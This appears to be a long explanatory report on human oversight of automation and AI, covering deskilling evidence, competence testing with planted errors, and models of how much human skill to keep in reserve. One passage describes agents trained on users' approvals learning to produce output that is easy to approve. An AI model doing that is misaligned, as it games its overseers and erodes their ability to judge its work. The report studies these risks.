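People also notice obstacles that the designers of a study did not think to measure. After finishing all their drives, the simulator participants answered open questions in writing. One complained, correctly, of having no influence over the car's speed. Others described the effort of readjusting after an abrupt change of control, or a wheel that pushed against them. Engineers can check such complaints and often fix the cause, so a low rating of control is worth investigating even if it proves mistaken.

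Feeling in control also matters for behaviour. George and colleagues cite research in which people who felt they had not caused an action were less willing to accept moral responsibility for its outcome. A driver who doesn't feel that she is causing the car's movements may not feel responsible for watching the road.

A high rating is much weaker evidence, because it can have many causes other than influence. Drivers felt understood by a car that could not adapt to them, and triage participants reported similar control whether or not they could change the decisions. More than half of the specialists in the causal-inference experiment thought a recommendation was more their own than the agent's, although a coin flip had largely determined their choices. George and colleagues accept that their questionnaire cannot show whether a system meets the conditions for meaningful human control, and that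 drivers may report feeling in control when they have little ability or authority.

The influence people feel they have sometimes matches their actual influence, as it did in Douer and Meyer's factory experiments. But those participants saw the system's output as they made each decision, so they could easily notice how often they departed from it. A driver or a triage doctor must judge what would have happened if she had acted differently, which is harder.

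A hospital could test its questionnaire by changing the radiologists' influence and seeing whether their answers change. In a training version of the brain-scan tool, it could disconnect the reject button for some sessions, so that rejected scans stay in the urgent queue. The radiologists would still see the queue as usual. If their ratings of control fall, the questionnaire can detect a complete loss of influence, though perhaps not a partial one. If the ratings stay the same, the hospital should not use them as evidence that its radiologists can change anything.

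## What competence does control require, and is it lost when the machine does the work?

A working reject button lets a radiologist change what happens to a patient, but she still has to know when to press it. That takes several kinds of competence, and she can have one without another.

### Four kinds of competence

| Kind of competence | What it means for the brain-scan tool | Someone who may lack only this |
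|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the domain | Recognising a bleed on a scan | An engineer who knows the tool's every weakness but can't read a scan |
| Knowledge of how this system fails | Knowing that the tool mistakes calcium deposits for blood | An excellent radiologist on her first day with the tool |
| Awareness of the current situation | Knowing what the tool has done tonight and what is still waiting | A radiologist back from a break, who doesn't know that the tool stopped receiving scans an hour ago |
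| Skill in the intervention itself | Calling off a mistaken page before treatment starts | A radiologist who can see that the page was wrong but has never had to stop one |

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Without telling the pilots, the researchers disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then introduced three faults.

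| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Pilot's heading indicator was off | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

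Almost every pilot noticed each fault, but many didn't look at the working instrument across the cockpit. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 worked out the problem at some point, yet 15 also flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, as they should, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times. Nearly all of the pilots would have passed a test that measured only whether they had noticed the fault.

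General AI literacy, which the EU's AI Act requires of organisations' staff, is a separate competence. A radiologist who has taken a course in it may know that AI systems make confident mistakes and that people trust them too readily. That could make her more suspicious of every flag, but it doesn't help her tell which flags are wrong. In signal detection terms, the course could shift her threshold without changing her d′. Experience with AI doesn't make up for gaps in domain knowledge either. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, give the example of experienced software developers who rely too much on an agent when they work in a programming language new to them.

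### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating most of a job can make the rest harder. The operator of an automated industrial process has to check that the automation is working and, if it isn't, either call a more experienced colleague or take over. She needs cognitive skill to find the fault and manual skill to take over. An experienced operator brings the output to a new level smoothly, with as few adjustments as possible, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target.

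Skills like these deteriorate without use, and automation removes most of the occasions for using them. The operator is then out of practice when she has to step in, which happens only when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before.

If a hospital's radiologists used to read all 5,000 brain scans and now read only the 500 that a tool flags, they have lost nine-tenths of their practice, including most of their practice with healthy brains. Radiologists who join later may never learn the skill. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) lists this as "never-skilling", alongside deskilling.

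But the argument implies a loss only if the machine takes away practice that the skill depends on. Some skills may last for years without use, and careful supervision may give enough practice in others. Experiments are needed to identify these skills.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date, so the study could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

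The doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

This rate measures unaided performance, but it is not a catch rate, because nobody knows how many adenomas there were to find. It falls if doctors miss more adenomas or if patients have fewer. The patients after the introduction were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022. The centres used the free capacity for patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many colonoscopies as before. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The centre with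 the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, as one would expect if its rate had been high partly by luck.

Another figure in the study makes this kind of explanation harder to dismiss. On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without AI a few months earlier, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. Either the loss of skill outweighed the tool's help, or something else had lowered detection for everyone. A comparison with similar centres that had not introduced AI could have shown which, but the study included none.

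Critics have also pointed out that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly in the study, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues is hard to square with genuine skill loss. But neither result is strong evidence against skill loss. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result, though the decrease narrowly missed significance (p = 0.071). Although advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, they are so rare that the study could have missed a rise or fall of nearly half.

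Even if the decline was real, lack of practice is a poor explanation for it. In the later period the doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI, and they did only 18% fewer unaided ones than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to assistance become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, requiring more unaided work might not solve the problem, since these doctors were already doing plenty of it.

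A later trial in Norway did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that substitutes for the adenoma rate and needs no laboratory result. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first phase and the last.

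These results don't rule out a loss of skill. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows for a fall to about 23%. AI had not improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their first and last phases were on average about 17 months apart, long enough for ordinary progress to hide some deskilling. Three of them did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase.

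Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a difference in study design could explain why the two results differ. When researchers measured unaided performance, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may therefore be real but temporary. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline, though learning over time could again have hidden a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. That is too little evidence to predict how much skill, if any, a hospital's doctors will lose.

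### What pilots keep and what they forget

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. The 16 in the experiment by Casner and colleagues had an average of 17,844 flying hours, and all had originally learned to fly on basic instruments. Only two still practised with the autopilot off and without the flight director, which shows the pilot which control movements to make. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer.

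The pilots had mostly kept their hand-flying skills. Using only basic instruments, they usually held their course, altitude and speed, though they were somewhat rusty. They were much worse at navigating without the computer. Seven pilots misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one made none of the navigation errors that the researchers recorded. The pilots still knew how to operate the beacon equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

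Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found a similar pattern in a 1971 study, which Casner and colleagues cite. After four months without flying, pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of a flight had deteriorated significantly.

The newer experiment had no test of the pilots' skills from before they began using automation and no comparison group that had flown without it, so some of the pilots' weaknesses may predate their use of it. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often also made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). The researchers suggest that following along while the computer navigates preserves the skill. That would be good for oversight, but the correlation may only reflect that weaker pilots also pay less attention.

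Other studies are less reassuring about hand flying. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an American airline transport licence. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots were less precise than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did.

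These findings are compatible with Casner's if hand flying becomes imprecise long before it becomes dangerous. Casner and colleagues counted a speed or altitude deviation as an error only if it exceeded 10 knots or 300 feet, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots strayed from the approach path. Haslbeck and Hoermann attribute the loss of skill to automation in their subtitle, but long-haul pilots also make only a few flights a month, so comparing them with short-haul pilots cannot separate the effect of the autopilot from the effect of landing so rarely.

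### Learning a skill with AI help

Pilots and senior doctors learned their jobs before the machine was introduced. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what happens when people have AI help from the start. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

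The group with AI averaged about 50%, and the group without it scored 4.15 points higher out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The paper gives the difference as 17%, and Anthropic's summary gives the average without AI as 67%. The difference in scores was statistically significant (p = 0.010), but the time the AI group saved was not. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test the skill a person checking an AI's code needs most. A likely reason is that people without AI ran into more errors, typically three instead of one, and had to resolve them on their own.

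The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
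| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The people who asked for explanations did about as well as those without AI. But the groups were very small and participants chose their own approach, so keener or better programmers may have been more likely to ask for explanations. Participants were also paid a flat fee for about an hour's work and told to go as fast as they could, so they had less reason to learn the library than an employee who will need it next month. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because agents require even less of the user, but the experiment tested only a chat assistant.

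Other trials had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mainly among people who had used it to explain concepts, and most of the gain remained a week later. In all three cases, the people who had the AI do the work learned least. None of the trials randomly assigned people to a particular way of using the AI, and an employer would want an experiment that did before writing a policy on how trainees may use it.

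### Rules that require practice

Practice is mandatory in nuclear power and aviation. To keep a licence active in the United States, a reactor operator has to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to the role. Operators also have to pass an operating test every year and a written examination every two years.

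An American airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, and may do them in an approved simulator. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots in general can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly by visual rules, as long as they carry no passengers. The limit is six months for instrument flying, which is more cognitively demanding.

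The shift and landing rules count occasions, which are easy to record and hard to dispute. They don't measure how well the person did or whether anything happened that required skill. A reactor operator can complete all seven shifts while the plant runs steadily and learn little about handling an emergency. The annual test is meant to cover that gap. The landing rule has a different weakness, because landings mostly exercise the hand-eye skills that seem to last best. A pilot can satisfy it without navigating by beacon or working out which of two altimeters is wrong.

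Airlines also train and test their pilots regularly, but this training helps only if it covers the faults pilots later face. In the simulator experiment, the seven pilots who at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training handled the three faults no better than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which prepares pilots only for those failures.

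The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, proposes similar requirements for people who work with AI, on the grounds that pilots "must regularly fly without autopilot". The 90-day rule requires less than this suggests, since three landings may involve only a few minutes of hand flying. Unaided practice is also hard to enforce when people work on a computer. In an early pilot study for their experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next one, which had stricter warnings, about 25% did.

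### Which skills are worth keeping?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make Bainbridge's problem worse. Users have to follow plans, tool calls and results that arrive faster than anyone can read them, and they get tired of approving requests. They also do less of the underlying work, so they gradually become worse at judging it. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that would arise if developers treated users' approvals as a sign of success and trained agents on them. Tired users who approve anything fluent would then teach the agents to produce output that is easy to approve.

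They sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer", but their evidence supports a more limited claim. Much of it comes from colonoscopy, aviation, essay writing and developers' own accounts, and they call for research on how people's abilities change in companies that use agents. Bainbridge's argument is also about people who stop doing the work, which is different from overseeing it. A developer practises a skill she needs when she traces an agent's bug to its cause, but not when she approves the fix without reading it, which current tools make very easy.

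The strongest reason not to worry about lost skills is that people have always let some go. Accountants no longer add up columns by hand, and Shen and Tamkin expect programmers to need to remember less syntax but still to read and debug code. *Managing the Human Fallback* treats the remaining skill as something a firm can choose to invest in, not merely as a by-product of automation. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that people who lose technical skills could improve their judgement instead, if they reflect on how their abilities are changing. That may be true of a commander deciding whether to use a weapon at all, but better judgement would not help a radiologist who can no longer tell calcium from blood.

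Whether a hospital can safely lose a skill depends on what else would catch the errors. Suppose a radiologist catches 50 of every 100 errors, and a separate automatic check catches 80. If the two are independent, 10 errors get past both, and if her catch rate falls to 30%, that rises to only 14. But suppose the 20 errors the check misses are all subtle ones, and she would have caught half of them before her skill declined. If those are the errors she can no longer recognise, all 20 get through instead of 10. If the check is a second AI model trained on similar scans, it could easily miss subtle errors in this way.

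The World Economic Forum piece proposes asking whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI. That standard is too strict for many tasks. People can check a finished sudoku without being able to solve it, and a well-chosen test, like the one that exposed the ignored refunds, can reveal a fault in a program to someone who could not have written the program. In colonoscopy, however, a doctor can notice that the AI has missed a growth only by finding it herself, so checking the AI takes the same skill as working without it. Doctors' ability to find growths unaided is therefore worth protecting even if the AI is never switched off.

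## How can competence be tested, and how much is enough?

A hospital that wants its radiologists to stay able to find bleeds without the tool has to know how well they can do it now and how well they need to do it. The easiest way to assess their current skill is to ask them. The hospital can also check which courses they have completed, or test them on scans whose correct answers it already knows.

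### Self-ratings, certificates and tests

A 2024 review by Lintner found 16 scales that measure how well people understand and use AI, and 13 of them rely on self-ratings. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, looked for studies that gave the same people both a self-rating questionnaire and a test with right answers. Three studies reported how the two scores correlated, and the pooled correlation was 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.16. At that level, a self-rating is almost useless for predicting a test score. The exact figure is uncertain, because all three studies came from one research programme, and the largest reported a p-value that does not fit its correlation and sample size.

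Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, used different questions and also found a weak link between self-ratings and test scores. They had 288 Taiwanese teachers rate themselves on 15 statements, such as whether they were skilled at using AI for daily tasks, and answer 25 multiple-choice questions. Correlations between the parts of the two measures ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Some teachers overestimated themselves and others did the opposite, so an employer could not correct the ratings by lowering them all.

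Self-reports can still be useful if they ask about habits. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire by Lau and colleagues on how people check AI output. People who scored higher also judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task. Fischer and Schraffenberger (2025), in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, propose a questionnaire on how much thought people put into decisions made with a machine's help. They point out that questionnaires are cheap and suit subjective matters such as perceived control. But nobody has validated their items yet, and someone who had just accepted a wrong recommendation could sincerely agree that the system helped her evaluate it.

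A course certificate shows that someone attended a course and perhaps passed its exam. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They assessed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. One randomly assigned group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. No group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice raising scores. Still, completing the course did not guarantee that physicians would catch the errors.

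People with the same training can also perform differently when the screen changes. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training received ChatGPT's recommendations for six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Physicians scored significantly higher if they also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light that combined three other models' ratings. A test result therefore applies to a person using a particular interface, and a hospital that changes the interface should test again.

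| Evidence | What it establishes about a radiologist | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | How competent she thinks she is | Whether she is right |
| Course certificate | That she attended and perhaps passed an exam | Whether she remembers the material and uses it |
| Knowledge test | That she knows how such tools fail | Whether she notices a failure while working |
| Performance test | How often she catches certain errors under certain conditions | How she would do with other errors or conditions |

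Performance tests are the best evidence of competence, but few exist for the newest kind of work, supervising AI agents. Verí found no validated test for individuals that covers everything this work requires. Such a test would have to include limiting the agent's permissions, noticing that its plan no longer fits, returning to a known good state, and checking its reports that it has finished.

### Tests that the AI could pass by itself

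A performance test that allows AI has a loophole, because a candidate may be able to pass by handing in the AI's answer. Peh and colleagues call the success rate of the best such shortcut the question's AI floor, *c*. If *F* is the probability that the candidate can do the human part of the task, her probability of passing is

P = c + (1 − c) × F

If candidates pass a question half the time even when they fail to do the human part, a candidate with a 40% chance of doing that part passes 70% of the time. A test made of such questions has to be three times as long as one without this 50% floor to measure ability with the same precision, at least for people whose ability matches the questions' difficulty.

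Testers can estimate the floor in advance by running the AI without a candidate. If the AI fails five runs in a row, they can be 95% confident only that the floor is below 45%. To be equally confident that it is below 10%, they need 29 failures in a row. Peh and colleagues, whose institute is developing a commercial test, have so far screened each question with five runs.

The loophole also affects tests of error-finding. When Peh and colleagues gave their AI model a faulty draft together with its source, it corrected every error in all 15 runs. A candidate who is allowed to consult such a model could get a perfect score without recognising any errors herself. The researchers therefore switch the AI off after the candidate submits her work, then ask her questions about the work. A hospital that wants to know whether a radiologist can find a bleed by herself should switch the tool off from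 the start.

### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with planted threats. In June 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the American aviation authority was introducing software that would show screeners fictional images of items such as guns and record their responses. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the idea to a 1964 work by Broadbent that discusses radar monitors and industrial inspectors. The practice is now part of official regulation, and the British government publishes an approved image library in *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2025).

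Threat image projection inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, she inspects the bag again without the inserted image. The airport can measure how often screeners catch the inserted threats during ordinary shifts, and the screeners get practice with threats they would otherwise almost never see.

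Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million such events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. To test the scores' consistency, they randomly split each screener's events into two sets and correlated the two catch rates across screeners. About 100 events per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average catch rate was below 90%. A reliability of 0.7 is adequate for comparing groups, but for decisions about individuals, such as whether to retrain someone, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 required 357 events per screener in the first half-year and 728 in the last, when no screener had that many.

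The requirement rose because the screeners became harder to tell apart. Their average catch rate increased, either because they had improved or because they had come to recognise the images. Low reliability can therefore mean nearly everyone is good. An airport that only wants to know whether a screener meets a minimum should look at the margin of error around her score.

Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose catch rate for planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But catch rates were higher for planted images than in the covert tests, where they averaged 79%, so a screener's score on planted images probably overstates how many real items they would catch.

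The system did not record false alarms properly because it counted rejected bags, many of which had broken a rule, for example by containing too much liquid. Without a false-alarm rate, the airport could not compute d′. Systems that show complete images of prepared bags can include harmless bags and so measure both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

A hospital could do something similar by attaching false flags to scans of healthy brains. If 3% of the 150 flags a radiologist reviews each night were planted, she would see 100 planted flags in about 22 nights. The software would have to reveal each one as soon as she answered, so that nobody tried to find a patient who didn't exist. Her score would cover only the kinds of error the hospital had planted, so if every planted flag marked a calcium deposit, the score would not measure how she handles blurred scans.

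### Separating the person from the checker

Planted errors can also measure how much of a team's performance would remain if its software failed. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) sets out a method for this. Its main example is an organisation whose staff review changes to important software with the help of an automated checker.

The organisation first specifies an error that its staff must be able to catch. It then collects new cases, some with that error and some without, for which independent experts have established the right answer. Staff review some of the cases with the checker and others without it. The organisation uses the catch and false-alarm rates to compute d′ separately for aided and unaided work, then squares both values.

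The reason for squaring is that independent evidence adds up in d′², not in d′. Suppose that the person and the checker each get a noisy impression of how wrong an output is, and that the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other. The best way to combine the impressions is a weighted average, whose precision (1 divided by the variance) is the sum of the two precisions. Since d′ is the distance between wrong and right outputs divided by the standard deviation of the noise, d′² is proportional to precision. Therefore

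aided d′² = unaided d′² + checker's d′²

Unaided d′² has two parts as well. The baseline is what people without the specific training can achieve, and the rest is the competence that the training and practice have added. In Gan and Gan's example, all false-alarm rates are 5%:

| | Catch rate | d′ | d′² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people without the checker | 12.6% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Staff without the checker | 50.0% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
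| Staff with the checker | 91.1% | 2.993 | 8.96 |
| Staff without the checker, if they are to catch 90% | 90.0% | 2.926 | 8.56 |

The checker contributes 8.96 − 2.71 = 6.25, and the staff's competence contributes 2.71 − 0.25 = 2.46. To catch 90% of the errors without the checker, the staff would need a competence of 8.56 − 0.25 = 8.31, about 3.4 times what they have. A manager who saw only the aided catch rate of 91.1% would think the staff already met the target.

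### When the contributions don't add up

The unaided score is useful whether or not the equation holds, because it directly measures what people can do without the checker. Dividing up the aided score is riskier, because it assumes that the two sources of evidence are independent and that people make the best possible use of the checker. Douer and Meyer treat the same sum as an upper limit.

An aid that only reports yes or no falls short of this limit even if people use it perfectly. According to *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020), a person and a yes-or-no aid that each have a d′ of 1 can reach a combined d′ of about 1.3, while the equation gives √2, or about 1.41. Subtracting the person's squared d′ from the combined squared d′ would put the aid's contribution at 1.3² − 1² = 0.69 instead of 1.

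People often fall further short. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants who compared faces with an algorithm's help were less accurate on average than the algorithm alone. If they had used its output perfectly, they would have been at least as accurate. In the factory experiment with rectangles, the weak inspectors reached a d′ of 2.0 with the accurate system. Subtracting their own d′² of 1 shows that the system contributed 2.0² − 1² = 3, less than its own d′² of 5.3.

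Gan and Gan address this by scoring the checker alone on the same cases. If it does better alone than the subtraction suggests, either its evidence overlaps with what people already know or people are not using that evidence fully, perhaps because they defer to the checker when they shouldn't. The gap shows how much information is lost, but not which of these is the cause.

An experiment can also fail to show that a checker helps experts. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, tested certified screeners and students on X-ray images of bags, with or without an automated aid. The students had a higher d′ with the aid, but the screeners did not. This is only weak evidence against the equation, because an aid that adds 1 to everyone's d′² raises a d′ of 1 to 1.41 but a d′ of 3 only to 3.16, and an experiment with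 15 people in each group could easily miss the smaller gain.

### How many cases a test needs

With 100 wrong and 100 correct cases, the standard error of the staff's unaided d′ is about 0.25, so the 95% confidence interval around 1.645 runs from about 1.16 to 2.13. At a 5% false-alarm rate, staff in that range would catch between 31% and 69% of errors. The test is precise enough to show that the staff are far from the 90% target, but not to rank two colleagues of similar ability.

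Most organisations have plenty of correct cases, so adding more to the test is an easy way to improve it. False alarms are rare, and 100 correct cases produce only about five, so the number of correct cases greatly affects precision. Using 400 instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.16.

Any pass mark also has to allow for uncertainty in test scores. A radiologist whose true ability is exactly at the pass mark will fail about half the time. If wrongly passing someone is much more dangerous than wrongly failing them, the hospital should set the mark above the level it needs, or retest borderline candidates.

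### From a target to a reserve

The calculation does not show whether the target should be 90%. Examiners often set pass marks with the Angoff method, which Peh and colleagues describe. Judges estimate how likely a minimally competent candidate is to get each question right, and the sum of their average estimates is the pass mark. If they put the chances of catching three planted errors at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the pass mark is 2.1 out of 3. This method bases the standard on what one can expect of people, which may be too low for dangerous work. Gan and Gan instead start from the share of errors the organisation has to catch.

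Meeting the target on the day of the test isn't enough if skills fade before anyone can train replacements. Two more quantities are needed to allow for this. The retention rate, *q*, is the share of competence that survives one period, such as a month, without new practice or training. The training lag, *L*, is the number of periods from the start of an interruption until newly begun training first helps. If *K\** is the competence that the target requires, the organisation needs a reserve of

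q^−(L−1) × K*

when the interruption starts. In Gan and Gan's example, *K\** is 1, *q* is 0.9 and *L* is 4. A team that starts with exactly 1 has 0.9 after one period, then 0.81 and 0.729, so it misses the target in every period but the first. To have 1 left in the fourth period, it must start with 0.9⁻³ = 1.372.

Applying the same factor to the software reviewers raises the required competence from 8.31 to 11.4. They would have to catch about 96% of errors at the start to still catch 90% in the fourth period. The result depends heavily on *q*. If *q* were 0.8, the factor would be 1.95 instead of 1.37.

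In principle, an organisation can estimate *q* by testing people, waiting, and testing them again. If their competence falls from 4 to 3.24 over two months without practice, then *q*² is 0.81 and *q* is 0.9. But with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases, each measurement of d′² has a standard error of about 0.8 even at the reviewers' level, which is more than the 0.76 decline. Gan and Gan suggest longer intervals, more cases or pooling people's results. If people practise between tests, the analysis must also include records of that practice. Random error in the first score makes *q* look too low, so Gan and Gan split the cases in half and use one half to correct for the error in the other.

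The training lag is easier to find, because most organisations know how long new staff take to become competent. An organisation can keep a smaller reserve if trainees are due to finish during the interruption, but not if it has only promised to start training people once the checker fails.

An organisation can also lower the competence it requires. If reviewers accept a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5% during an interruption, they need a competence of only 4.26 to catch 90% of errors. The organisation might also use a second checker or postpone its decisions. A hospital cannot postpone a decision about a suspected bleed, but it may well tolerate more false alarms for a few weeks.

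### A better checker and a weaker fallback

Gan and Gan also simulated how much competence three organisations would choose to maintain. The organisations differ only in the quality of their checkers. Each pays for practice and training, suffers harm from missed errors, and chooses the policy with the lowest expected total cost. Each organisation's checker works for a long time and then fails.

| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Best checker |
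|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's own d′² | 2.25 | 6.25 | 16 |
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Catch rate while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Catch rate when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Catch rate one period later | 75.6% | 56.7% | 36.2% |
| Catch rate ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

When the checker finds nearly everything, extra human skill prevents few errors, so the organisation knowingly spends less on it, even after counting all the harm. Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses fewer errors than the one with the weakest (8.8% compared with 15.0%), but it misses far more during interruptions.

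These results come from a simulation with parameters that Gan and Gan chose for illustration, so 21.5% is not a forecast for any real workplace. It is also the worst case; on average over all the simulated interruptions, the organisation with the best checker catches about 28% of errors in the first period. The simulated checker is down 20% of the time, which is a lot for a commercial service, but if failures were rarer, the organisation would have even less reason to maintain its staff's skills.

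The more important assumption is that competence falls by 15% per period unless the organisation pays for practice or training, and that working alongside the checker does nothing to maintain it. But the Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no clear loss of skill after doctors had worked with AI. If supervising the checker is good practice, the best checker need not leave people so poorly prepared to take over.

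Other assumptions make the simulation too optimistic. It assumes that staff use the checker's evidence perfectly, which the face-matching participants did not, so a real team might catch fewer than 99.3% of errors with the same checker. It also assumes that everyone notices at once when the checker stops working. If it failed without anyone noticing, staff could keep trusting its clean results and might catch fewer than 21.5% of errors. Regularly testing the checker on current cases would help reveal such a failure. The quick recovery depends on training that helps from the next period on, whereas the reserve example assumes a lag of four periods. With a longer lag, recovery would start later, although an organisation that expected this might keep more skill in reserve.

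The model's central mechanism, that a better checker lowers the value of human skill, is less fragile. It holds whenever the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%. Under stricter limits, skill and a weak checker can reinforce each other, but the mechanism still holds if the checker catches at least half of the errors without trained staff.

An organisation can avoid the weak fallback by requiring a minimum unaided catch rate, regardless of its cost calculation. In the simulation, a 50% minimum doesn't increase the total cost with the two weaker checkers, because organisations using them already maintain enough skill to meet it. With the best checker, it raises the total cost by about 15%.

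## What does intervening cost the person who does it?

A person who has the skill to find an error still has to decide whether to act on it. Acting takes effort and can get her into trouble, so she may accept an output even when she doubts it.

### When it pays to intervene

Suppose the brain-scan tool has cleared a scan, and the radiologist suspects a bleed. Let p be the chance that the tool is wrong. If it is wrong and she lets the result stand, the patient suffers harm L. If it is right and she overrides it, a healthy patient takes a place in the urgent queue, which does harm W to the people waiting. Overriding costs her c in either case. She can expect a loss of pL if she leaves the result alone and c + (1 − p)W if she overrides it, so it pays to override when

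p > (c + W) / (L + W)

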